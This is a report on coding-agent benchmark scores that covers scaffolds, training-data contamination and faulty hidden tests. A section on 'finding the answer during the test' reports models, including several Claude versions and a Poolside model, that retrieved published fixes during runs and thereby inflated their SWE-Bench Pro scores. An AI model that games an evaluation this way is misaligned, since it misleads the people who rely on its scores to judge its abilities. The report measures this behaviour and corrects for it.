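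The data company Snowflake built a test from 65 changes to its private code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the company's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts. The score would be lower with one attempt per task, but the result shows that a test built from private code isn't necessarily hard.

| Test | Top score | GPT-6 Astra | Who reports it |
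|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 99.4% | 96.9% | The benchmark's developers |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.3% | 71.4–72.3% | A leaderboard cited by Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| FrontierSWE v2, partial credit | 69.9% | 65.5% | Anthropic |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% | The benchmark's developers |
| ViBench 2.0, fully working applications | At most 65% | – | Replit |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | Anthropic |
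| Terminal-Bench 3.0, all fields | 43.5% | – | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| SWE Atlas, questions about code | About 30% at launch | – | The benchmark's developers |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, full credit only | 26.6% | 23.4% | The benchmark's developers |

GPT-6 Astra scores from 23.4% to 96.9%, depending on the test and the grading. Among the tests with recent scores, FrontierCode and ExpertCrowd-SWE most clearly leave models room to improve. SWE Atlas and Terminal-Bench also left plenty of room, but their scores in the table are older. Scores can rise quickly, as they did on the public part of ViBench, where the share of fully working applications went from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family.

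## How much of the rise comes from the software around the model?

In 2024, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite from 2.67% to 18.0% without any change to the model. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a much simpler scaffold, whose main loop is about 100 lines of code. That is one point higher than the score Anthropic reported, so better scaffolds can't explain most of the rise since 2024. But scaffolds still matter a lot for some models. GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro with OpenAI's coding agent than with a plain command line.

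### From a single answer to a loop

In the first SWE-bench test, the models had to write a patch in one go. They couldn't look for a file that the keyword search had missed, and they couldn't run the code.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, replaced the single prompt with a loop. On each turn, the model writes a short thought and one command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. The model can use the ordinary Linux command line, but the team added tools designed for language models:

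- **Search** finds file names or text and lists at most 50 results. If there are more, the scaffold shows none and asks for a narrower search.
- **The file viewer** shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time.
- **The editor** replaces a range of lines. It rejects changes that introduce serious errors, such as faulty syntax, and tells the model what went wrong.
- **History management** shortens every output before the last five to a single line.

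In one SymPy task, the model opened a 3,093-line file and replaced lines 404 to 407 to add a check to a condition. The viewer then showed the new code. Most runs begin with a search or a short script that reproduces the bug. After the first few turns, the model mostly alternates between editing the code and running it. A run ends when the model submits its work or the cost reaches $4.

The results with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks separate the effect of having a loop from the effect of the special tools:

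| Setup | Score | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|
| File search, one answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's tools | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The loop added about eight points and the tools another seven. (The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 10.7 points because it uses a command-line run without a worked example in the prompt, which scored 7.33%.)

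On the full SWE-bench, the new scaffold also changed which model scored higher. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo with file search (3.79% to 1.31%) but scored lower with SWE-agent (10.46% to 12.47%). Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent's tools for GPT-4 Turbo.

The team then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and tested GPT-4 Turbo on Lite again:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
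| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% |
| 30 lines in the file viewer | 14.3% |
| Whole file in the viewer | 12.7% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |

A score of 18% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. The editor made a difference of 23 tasks, which is more convincing. Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the model tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or context window.

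GPT-4 Turbo needed this help because its file edits often failed. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of its runs on the full benchmark. A model sorted the failed Lite runs by cause and attributed 23.4% to a series of bad edits. About half of the failures were wrong or overly narrow fixes, which a better editor wouldn't have prevented.

### A fixed pipeline instead of an agent

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that the models of the time were poor at planning their own work. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns, and one early mistake could mislead it for the rest of the run. In their scaffold, the programmers decide the order of the steps:

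1. **Locate the code.** The model sees the project's folder structure and picks suspicious files. A separate search adds files whose code resembles the issue. The model then looks at the names of the classes and functions in these files, chooses the relevant ones, reads them in full and marks the places to edit.
2. **Write patches.** The model receives the marked code and the issue and writes several candidate patches.
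3. **Select one.** The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the scaffold runs them on the original code to find one that does. It ranks the patches using this test and the project's existing tests, then submits the best one.

Agentless solved 32.0% of the Lite tasks, more than any open-source agent at the time, at a cost of $0.70 per task. But it wrote several patches per task and chose among them, while SWE-agent's 18% came from one attempt, so the result doesn't show that planning was useless. *PatchPilot* (2025) also points out that because Agentless follows a fixed order, it can't go back and revise its work when no candidate passes the tests, whereas an agent can.

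The pipeline remained useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), a report on a family of models, describes simplifying the pipeline's search for the right code in order to focus reinforcement learning on writing the patch.

### A hundred lines of code

In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that mini-swe-agent had scored 65% on Verified. The SWE-agent team had built it after asking whether an agent could be a hundred times simpler and still work nearly as well.

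Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes the agent's main loop. The scaffold sends the conversation to the model, runs the command in the model's reply, adds the output to the conversation and repeats until the task is done. The model has only the command line, with no special search tool or editor. The agent's famous 100 lines contain only this loop, while Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the agent's code at about 9,000 lines.

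Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74% with mini-swe-agent, according to the scaffold's PyPI page. In September 2026, vals.ai listed three models from different companies above 96% using the same scaffold: Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%.

Even this simple agent has changed over time. Version 1 looks for commands in the model's text, while version 2 uses the tool-calling feature of the companies' interfaces. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

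Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, run a similar loop with much more software around it. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), such products give the model lengthy standing instructions and separate tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. They also control how much of the earlier conversation to keep, and they isolate the commands from the rest of the computer. Some companies reportedly also train their models to work with a particular agent.

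### Thirty-five releases of one agent

Developers update these products often. OpenAI's Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week in the period that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied. To see whether updates improved results, the team tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent. They used the same Qwen model for every release and ran it on their own server, so it couldn't change without their knowledge. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of ten minutes per task.

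The average resolve rate was 30.5%, and the team found no statistically significant trend. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases had the highest. Tokens per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases had longer instructions and took more turns, and the agent resends the whole conversation on every turn.

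The 16-point range probably exaggerates the differences between releases. The two runs gave different results on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for a release's average score on these 50 tasks. With that much noise, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about ten points.

The lack of a trend is also weaker evidence than it seems. A real improvement of two or three points would be hard to detect with 50 tasks, and the ten-minute limit may have lowered the newer releases' scores, since they took more turns. The study still rules out a large, steady improvement for this model under these conditions.

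### Three models in three scaffolds

Dan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing three open models, each in three scaffolds, on all 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2. mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode also have tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they don't limit how long a command can run.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points | Hard tasks solved, in the same order |
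|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 43, 44 and 44 of 51 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 45, 41 and 45 of 51 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 29, 21 and 32 of 51 |

GLM-5.3 did about equally well in all three scaffolds. For Kimi K3, the only statistically significant difference was OpenCode's 1.7-point lead over Pi (p = 0.03). The team made six comparisons for these two models, so at least one result like this would appear by chance about one time in six. The difference was much clearer for Inkling, which solved 48 more tasks in OpenCode than in Pi.

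The scaffold sometimes affected token use more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, though its scores differed by less than two points. But GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold.

Some failures were unrelated to the model's ability to fix the code. Agents in Pi and OpenCode sometimes rebuilt part of a project using a version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) that differed from the grader's. This crashed the grader and caused 13 attempts to fail. Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and other records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and also concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

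Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in whether a task was solved each factor explains. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Particular combinations of model and scaffold add 0.4%. The remaining 65%, which the team describes as variation between runs, also includes cases where a scaffold helped with some tasks and hurt with others, because each model attempted each task only once per scaffold.

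The figure of 0.3% makes scaffolds seem less important than they are. Success or failure on a single task is hard to predict, so even a large difference in average scores explains little of the variance in outcomes. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate was 2.67% with file search and 18.0% with SWE-agent, nearly seven times as high. If half the attempts used each setup, the choice of setup would explain only about 6% of the variance.

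High scores also limit what this experiment can show. GLM-5.3 failed only 28 tasks in its worst scaffold, so no other scaffold could have raised its score by more than 4.4 points. The experiment can reveal a scaffold that holds a model back, as Pi did with Inkling, and it can compare costs, but it can't show how much a better scaffold would help the strongest models with work that is still difficult for them. GLM-5.3's results barely changed on the 51 hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, but a difference of one task is weak evidence.

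### More attempts at the same task

A scaffold can also raise a score by letting the model write several patches and submitting the best one. AlphaCode did this with contest problems, and Agentless did it with GitHub issues. The result still counts as pass@1 because the system submits only one patch, so readers can't tell from the score how many patches the model wrote. According to the SWE-bench team, the main Verified leaderboard includes both these systems and simple loops.

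In the Qwen Code study's two runs, the average run solved 30.5% of tasks, and on 12.3% of tasks one run succeeded where the other failed. A system that always picked the right patch from the two would therefore solve about 37%, six points more than a single run. By comparison, 35 releases of the agent produced no clear gain.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 solved 614 tasks in mini-swe-agent, 620 in Pi, and 635 in at least one of the two. Always picking the correct patch when either scaffold produced one would give a score of 98.9%, 2.3 points more than Pi alone. The model's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 0.9 points.

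Both results are upper limits, because perfect selection would require the hidden tests. A real system must use tests that the model writes or that the project already has, and these can fail to cover the cases that the patch gets wrong. In 2021, when Codex-S chose among 100 of its own programs for each HumanEval problem, it achieved only about a sixth of the gain that perfect selection would have given.

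Combining models can also raise scores. SWE-bench (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 took turns within the same run. Together they solved 333 of the 500 Verified tasks, more than either solved alone.

### Do scaffolds matter less than in 2024?

Results for the strongest models suggest that they need little software around them to score well. Claude Opus 5 needed only a command line to match Anthropic's reported score on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS also tested two older Claude models with a plain command line and got scores close to or above Anthropic's.

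OpenAI's models are an important exception. CAIS tested several of them in both Codex and Terminus-2, its simple command-line scaffold, and all did better in Codex. The table sets these results beside other comparisons with the same model:

| Model | Benchmark | Weaker setup | Stronger setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite | 2.67%, file search | 18.0%, SWE-agent | 15.3 |
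| GPT-5 | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminus-2 | Codex | About 25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4%, Terminus-2 | 52.1%, Codex | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3%, Terminus-2 | 50.7%, Codex | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5%, Terminus-2 | 54.7%, Codex | 4.2 |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1%, Pi | 91.6%, OpenCode | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0%, Pi | 97.7%, OpenCode | 1.7 |

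GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored higher in Codex than the full GPT-5.4 did in Terminus-2. A comparison of those two scores would have ranked the weaker model first because each model ran in a different scaffold.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives further evidence that scaffolds still mattered after 2024. Changing the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* interprets these figures as percentage points. Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on such scores, especially for weaker models. It also cites a smaller effect from how testers connect to the model, with OpenAI reporting gains of up to 3% on Verified when they use its newer API.

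The same models also scored higher after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold on 12 February 2026, but the upgrade also changed the token limits and test environments, so the scaffold may account for only part of the gain. The new scaffold gives every model a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. It also shows the model after each turn how many tokens it has left.

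GPT-4 Turbo's largest gain came from replacing a single prompt with a loop, which every scaffold in the later comparisons already has. The remaining differences depend on how well a model uses unfamiliar or basic tools. The gap between Terminus-2 and Codex shrank from about 25 points for GPT-5 to 4.2 for GPT-5.4, but it was still above 12 points for the two smaller GPT-5.4 models. Inkling, the weakest of the three models in the V2 experiment, also depended most on its scaffold. Part of that pattern arises because the stronger models had less room to gain.

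On Verified, the score rose by almost 64 points between GPT-4o in Agentless in August 2024 and Claude Opus 5 in mini-swe-agent two years later. Even a scaffold effect as large as GPT-5's 25 points would account for less than half of that rise, and the newer scaffold gives the model less guidance. Agentless had to direct GPT-4o to the right file, prompt it for several patches and choose one. Opus 5 gets a command line and chooses where to look, what to change and when to test.

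## How much of the rise comes from answers the models had seen or looked up?

A model can pass a task without solving it by reproducing a published solution from its training data (contamination) or finding one during the test (lookup). On SWE-bench Verified, excluding tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data lowers the ten best scores from 2025 by four to eight points. On SWE-Bench Pro, blocking access to published fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points. Neither effect is large enough to explain the rise since 2023, but lookup accounts for more than half of one recent gain on a related test.

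### Old and new problems

HumanEval has been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on its problems and solutions. Developers try to remove such text from their training data by searching for matching passages, but *LiveCodeBench* points out that reworded copies can slip through.

LiveCodeBench compared models' scores on HumanEval with their scores on newer contest problems. Some models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4, did well on both. Others, mostly open models that developers had fine-tuned, did well only on HumanEval. These may have been trained on the HumanEval problems themselves (contamination) or just on similar short exercises, and the comparison doesn't show which. Most of the rise on HumanEval comes from models that did well on both, so contamination probably explains little of it, at least up to early 2024.

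A more direct test for contest problems uses the dates of the contests. If a model does much better on problems from before its training cutoff (the date when its training data ends) than on later ones, it has probably seen some of the earlier problems.

DeepSeek-Instruct, an open model released in September 2023, is a clear case of a model that had seen answers. Its score dropped sharply on problems that the contest site LeetCode published after August 2023. GPT-4o's score dropped on problems published after October 2023, which matches its stated training cutoff, and Codestral's dropped after January 2024. If harder problems were the cause, all three scores should have dropped in the same month. The mix of difficulty across the whole benchmark also changed little. Hard problems made up 22% of the 162 problems from before September 2023 and 25% of the 349 later ones.

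Comparing models only on problems published after their training cutoffs requires a steady supply of new problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes version 6 of LiveCodeBench as 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A model whose training data runs past April 2025 could have seen any of them.

The live contest results from 2026 don't have this weakness, since the problems were new.

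### Signs that models remember SWE-bench

The same comparison doesn't work within SWE-bench Verified. All of its tasks date from before October 2023, when SWE-bench came out, and the models that now score highest on it trained on later data. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of memorization.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't see any of the project's files. OpenAI's o3 did best:

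| Source of the issues | Correct file | Correct file, leaving out issues that mention file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

(These figures come from the paper's charts. Its abstract gives 53% as the highest score on other projects.)

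Some of this is ordinary knowledge, since a programmer who has used Django for years can also guess where a bug is. OpenAI screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which may make the right file easier to guess. But o3 still did ten points better on the other SWE-bench tasks, which weren't selected this way, than on newer issues from the same projects. Memory probably explains part of that gap, although developers may also have moved files since the model was trained.

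In another test, the researchers showed eight models the code just before each changed passage and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the Verified tasks. A good programmer could guess some of these passages, since about a third of the tasks need an edit of only one or two lines.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash more directly about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the reference patch and the tests, and could adapt its questions over 15 turns. One model rated how much new information the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

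All three models reproduced some fixes or task text. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash described a Django issue about usernames and wrote out the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, and the comment above them.

A remembered fix doesn't always work, as GPT-5.2's example shows. The task was to stop Django from querying its database when a login has no username. Given part of the description, GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition that the fix adds, but put it in the wrong place. The real fix checks the condition after Django has looked for the username under another field name, such as "email", while GPT-5.2's version checks it before. That version would reject logins that supply the username only under the other name.

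OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning refers to a later version of Django that added a parameter with this name. These 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them the model solved from memory. It also doesn't estimate how much contamination raises scores overall.

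### Disguising the projects

To measure the effect on scores, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in Verified. Their software renames files, classes and functions throughout a project, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reorders functions, rewrites the code around the bug and rewords the issue. After reordering or rewriting code, the team ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

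| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |

The drop for Gemini may overstate the effect, because the team tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks that had shown the strongest signs of memorization.

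On the three models where the team tested each change separately, the new names alone lowered scores by six to seven points. Rewording the issue had no effect on two of them and lowered the third's score by two points. The models also had to search more. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

These drops don't measure contamination directly, because they may also reflect the loss of familiarity with Django, which is useful in real work and different from having seen the answer. The new names could also make the code harder for anyone to understand, since `LedgerSuite` lacks the clue that `QuerySet` gives about what the class does.

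The team checked for this by testing GPT-5.4 mini on 110 issues that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks much harder by itself, but the check is weak because a drop of the same proportion as on Verified would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

### BenchChecker: was the fix in the training data?

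In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) left the tasks unchanged and used a two-stage method to try to identify the ones a model had probably trained on.

The first stage tests whether the training data included the project. The software finds passages that occur repeatedly in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere. It shows the model the text before that word and checks whether the model can supply it. If the model gets k out of n words right, the basic calculation is

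p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where P₀ is the chance of getting a word right in a project the model has never seen. The result is the probability of doing at least this well without having seen the project. For example, if P₀ is 0.1 and the model gets 6 of 20 words right, p is about 0.011, which is strong evidence that the project was in the training data. The actual method also gives more weight to words that are rare or hard to guess from the context.

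The second stage checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Model developers usually train on recent copies of projects, so a fix that remained was probably in the training data. The software searches for code similar to the reference patch. If the result is unclear, it replaces the patch with the later code and runs the task's tests.

The team validated the method on open models with known training data. For StarCoder2, one of these models, the method identified 98% of the contaminated tasks in Verified and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones.

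Wu and colleagues then applied it to leaderboard results up to October 2025. In the first stage, they found every project in the training data of every commercial model they analysed, so only the second stage distinguished between tasks. A "clean" task is therefore one whose fix the developers had removed or heavily rewritten by the cutoff.

The table shows the best entry for six of the models. The last column is recalculated to give the clean tasks the same mix of estimated working times as the full benchmark.

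| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% (17 of 132) | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% (43 of 129) | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% (73 of 141) | 55.2% |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% (122 of 174) | 73.9% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% (130 of 174) | 77.6% |
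| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% (96 of 149) | 67.7% |

Wu and colleagues report these drops as shares of the original score. By that measure, the effect of contamination fell from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, a ByteDance model, and they conclude that newer models rely less on memory. Those two figures are the extremes, and the other models from 2025 lost 8.7% to 14.7% of their scores. Relative drops also make the change look larger because GPT-4 had a low original score. GPT-4 lost 9.5 percentage points and Doubao-Seed lost 4.1.

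Part of each drop comes from the clean tasks being harder. About 15% of the 174 clean tasks for Doubao-Seed would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. Adjusting for this reduces Doubao-Seed's drop from 4.1 points to 1.2, and GPT-5's from 7.4 to 4.1. The adjustment uses only the developers' time estimates, so the clean tasks may still be harder in other ways. For example, developers may be more likely to rewrite complicated code.

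The results for longer tasks are even less certain. On tasks estimated at one to four hours, each of the top ten entries lost at least 20% of its score when only the clean tasks were counted. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of the 42 tasks in this group, including 9 of the 25 clean ones. At its rate on all 42, it would have solved about 11 of the clean tasks, so its drop amounts to about two tasks. The ten results also aren't independent, because the entries share most of these tasks and seven of them use Claude 4 models.

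The method can also miss contamination. A model may have seen the fix for a "clean" task in an older copy of the project, or read about it in a discussion. Contamination could therefore have a larger effect than the table suggests.

None of these entries is from 2026, when scores passed 90%, but scores that high leave little room for a large gap. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, so it failed 20 tasks. Even if all 20 were among the 174 tasks that were clean for Doubao-Seed, it would have solved 154 of them, or 88.5%, about 14 points more than Doubao-Seed did. However, some of these tasks may not be clean for Claude Opus 5, which has a later cutoff.

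### Issues from after the training cutoff

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply LiveCodeBench's idea to repository tasks by continually collecting new GitHub issues. The 110 new issues in the check on disguised projects came from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set. GPT-5.4 mini solved 17.27% of them, compared with 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified.

Contamination probably doesn't explain all of this 30-point gap. On the disguised projects, where the model had fewer familiar names to rely on, it still solved 35.6% of the Verified tasks. That is twice its score on the new issues, which suggests the new issues were harder.

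GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do on new issues. Tests with specially written tasks are better evidence. The best models solve about 72% of the tasks in DeepSWE, for which the project's own developers have published no fix that a model could remember.

### Finding the answer during the test

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. The main example is looking up the answer. A developer working on a new bug can search the web for help, but can't copy the fix from the project's future code.

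Auditors check whether a model looked up a solution by reading the record of its run. To measure how much looking up solutions affected the score, they block the sources and run the test again.

Training can encourage models to look up answers, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever makes the tests pass. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Martin describes a model that the AI company Poolside was training, whose score on SWE-Bench Pro "leapt 20%" over a weekend, to about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't show the same jump, and the team attributed it to the model looking up answers.

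ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) is a second-hand report of an audit by Datacurve, whose own benchmark, DeepSWE, competes with SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used published fixes in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most models hadn't done so.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, ran a larger audit. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used a model to review the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, with the pass results hidden. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

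Models sometimes infer that a fix already exists. In one run on another benchmark, the model couldn't reproduce a bug because the test machine had a newer version of the program without the bug. The model inferred that someone had already solved the issue and searched for the solution.

### Scores with the sources blocked

Jain then repeated the tests without the projects' later history and with almost no internet access. He also used SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages. The Claude and GPT models in the table ran at the highest reasoning effort he lists for them.

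| Model | Benchmark | Sources available | Sources blocked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multilingual | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
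| GPT-5.4 | Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 would apparently have solved most of the looked-up tasks anyway. It scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, which is about 637 solved tasks, and it retrieved the fix for 63% of those, or about 400. With the sources blocked, it solved only about 100 fewer. The share of runs with lookup is therefore a poor guide to how much the score is inflated.

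Dan and colleagues found a similar problem while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. An unnamed leading model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the source blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test.

They also cite a larger effect from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the other repaired version of the benchmark. After its developers blocked the sources, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs would produce changes in both directions, so it can explain only a small part of the drop. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss of 171 is about 23 percentage points.

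Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells models that compete with Claude, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's benchmark. However, Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate audit.

The size of the drop also depends on the setup. Jain notes that models looked up more answers when the prompt told them to work without stopping. His test environments were older copies that still contained the projects' later history, which the SWE-bench team has since removed from its own environments. Blocking the internet also cuts off legitimate help, such as documentation, so some of the drop may be unrelated to copied fixes.

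Readers can't simply subtract Cursor's 14 points from other published scores. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is lower than Cursor's result with the sources blocked. CAIS removed the projects' history and blocked GitHub in its own tests, and its score for Opus 4.6 was still higher than Anthropic's. This fits Jain's finding that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro.

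### How much of the rise is left?

Contamination and lookup affect the trend differently. Here are the gains between an older and a newer model before and after each correction:

| Comparison | Gain in original scores | Gain after correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Doubao-Seed, Verified | 56.4 points | 61.8 points | Clean tasks only |
| GPT-4 to Doubao-Seed, Verified | 56.4 points | 62.6 points | Clean tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
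| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Multilingual | 14.8 points | 6.0 points | Sources blocked |

Removing the contaminated tasks makes the rise from 2023 to 2025 slightly larger, because the older model lost more points than the newer one. With fewer than 200 clean tasks per model, though, that difference could be due to chance. The result also assumes that the remaining tasks are uncontaminated. If newer models have memorized more old versions of the code than GPT-4 had, the corrected gain is too high.

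Lookup has a much greater effect on the recent trend, because the newer Claude models look up answers far more often. On SWE-bench Multilingual, lookup accounts for about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. It can also change which model appears better. GPT-5.4 is almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 when the sources are available and about one point behind when they are blocked.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the best reported score rose 57 points in nine months. If lookup inflated the final score by as much as in the three audits (14 to 23 points) and didn't affect the first score, 34 to 43 points of the rise would remain. That range is probably too low, since Anthropic's score for Opus 4.8 shows no sign of such inflation. Larger budgets also account for part of the rise.

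By October 2026, the best systems no longer needed to look up answers to score highly on these tasks. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open, 32 of Opus 5's 642 runs contacted sites that host code, and 25 of those runs downloaded the task's own project. With access blocked, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks. The models may still have seen the fixes in training, because all the fixes in V2 were public before these models came out.

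## How far do faulty tests distort the scores?

Some hidden tests check too little and let faulty code pass, which raises scores. Others require details the task never mentions and so reject correct code, which lowers scores and can cap them. Both faults are common in repository benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, weak tests probably added about six points to the scores of three systems that researchers examined in 2025. OpenAI found serious faults, mostly overly strict tests, in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

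### One example of each fault

One SWE-Bench Pro task is to add a new cache to Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The cache should store results so that Flipt doesn't have to compute them again. Dan and colleagues found that the tests check only what happens when the cache runs into an error, so a patch passes even if its cache never stores anything.

The opposite fault, where tests can reject a correct patch, occurs in pylint-4551, a task in SWE-bench Verified. Pylint checks Python code and comes with a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. Even if a patch produces correct diagrams,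 the tests crash before they check anything unless the patch has a function with that name in the right file.

Both Jimenez and colleagues' filter for new names and OpenAI's screening of Verified missed this task.

### How many passing patches are wrong?

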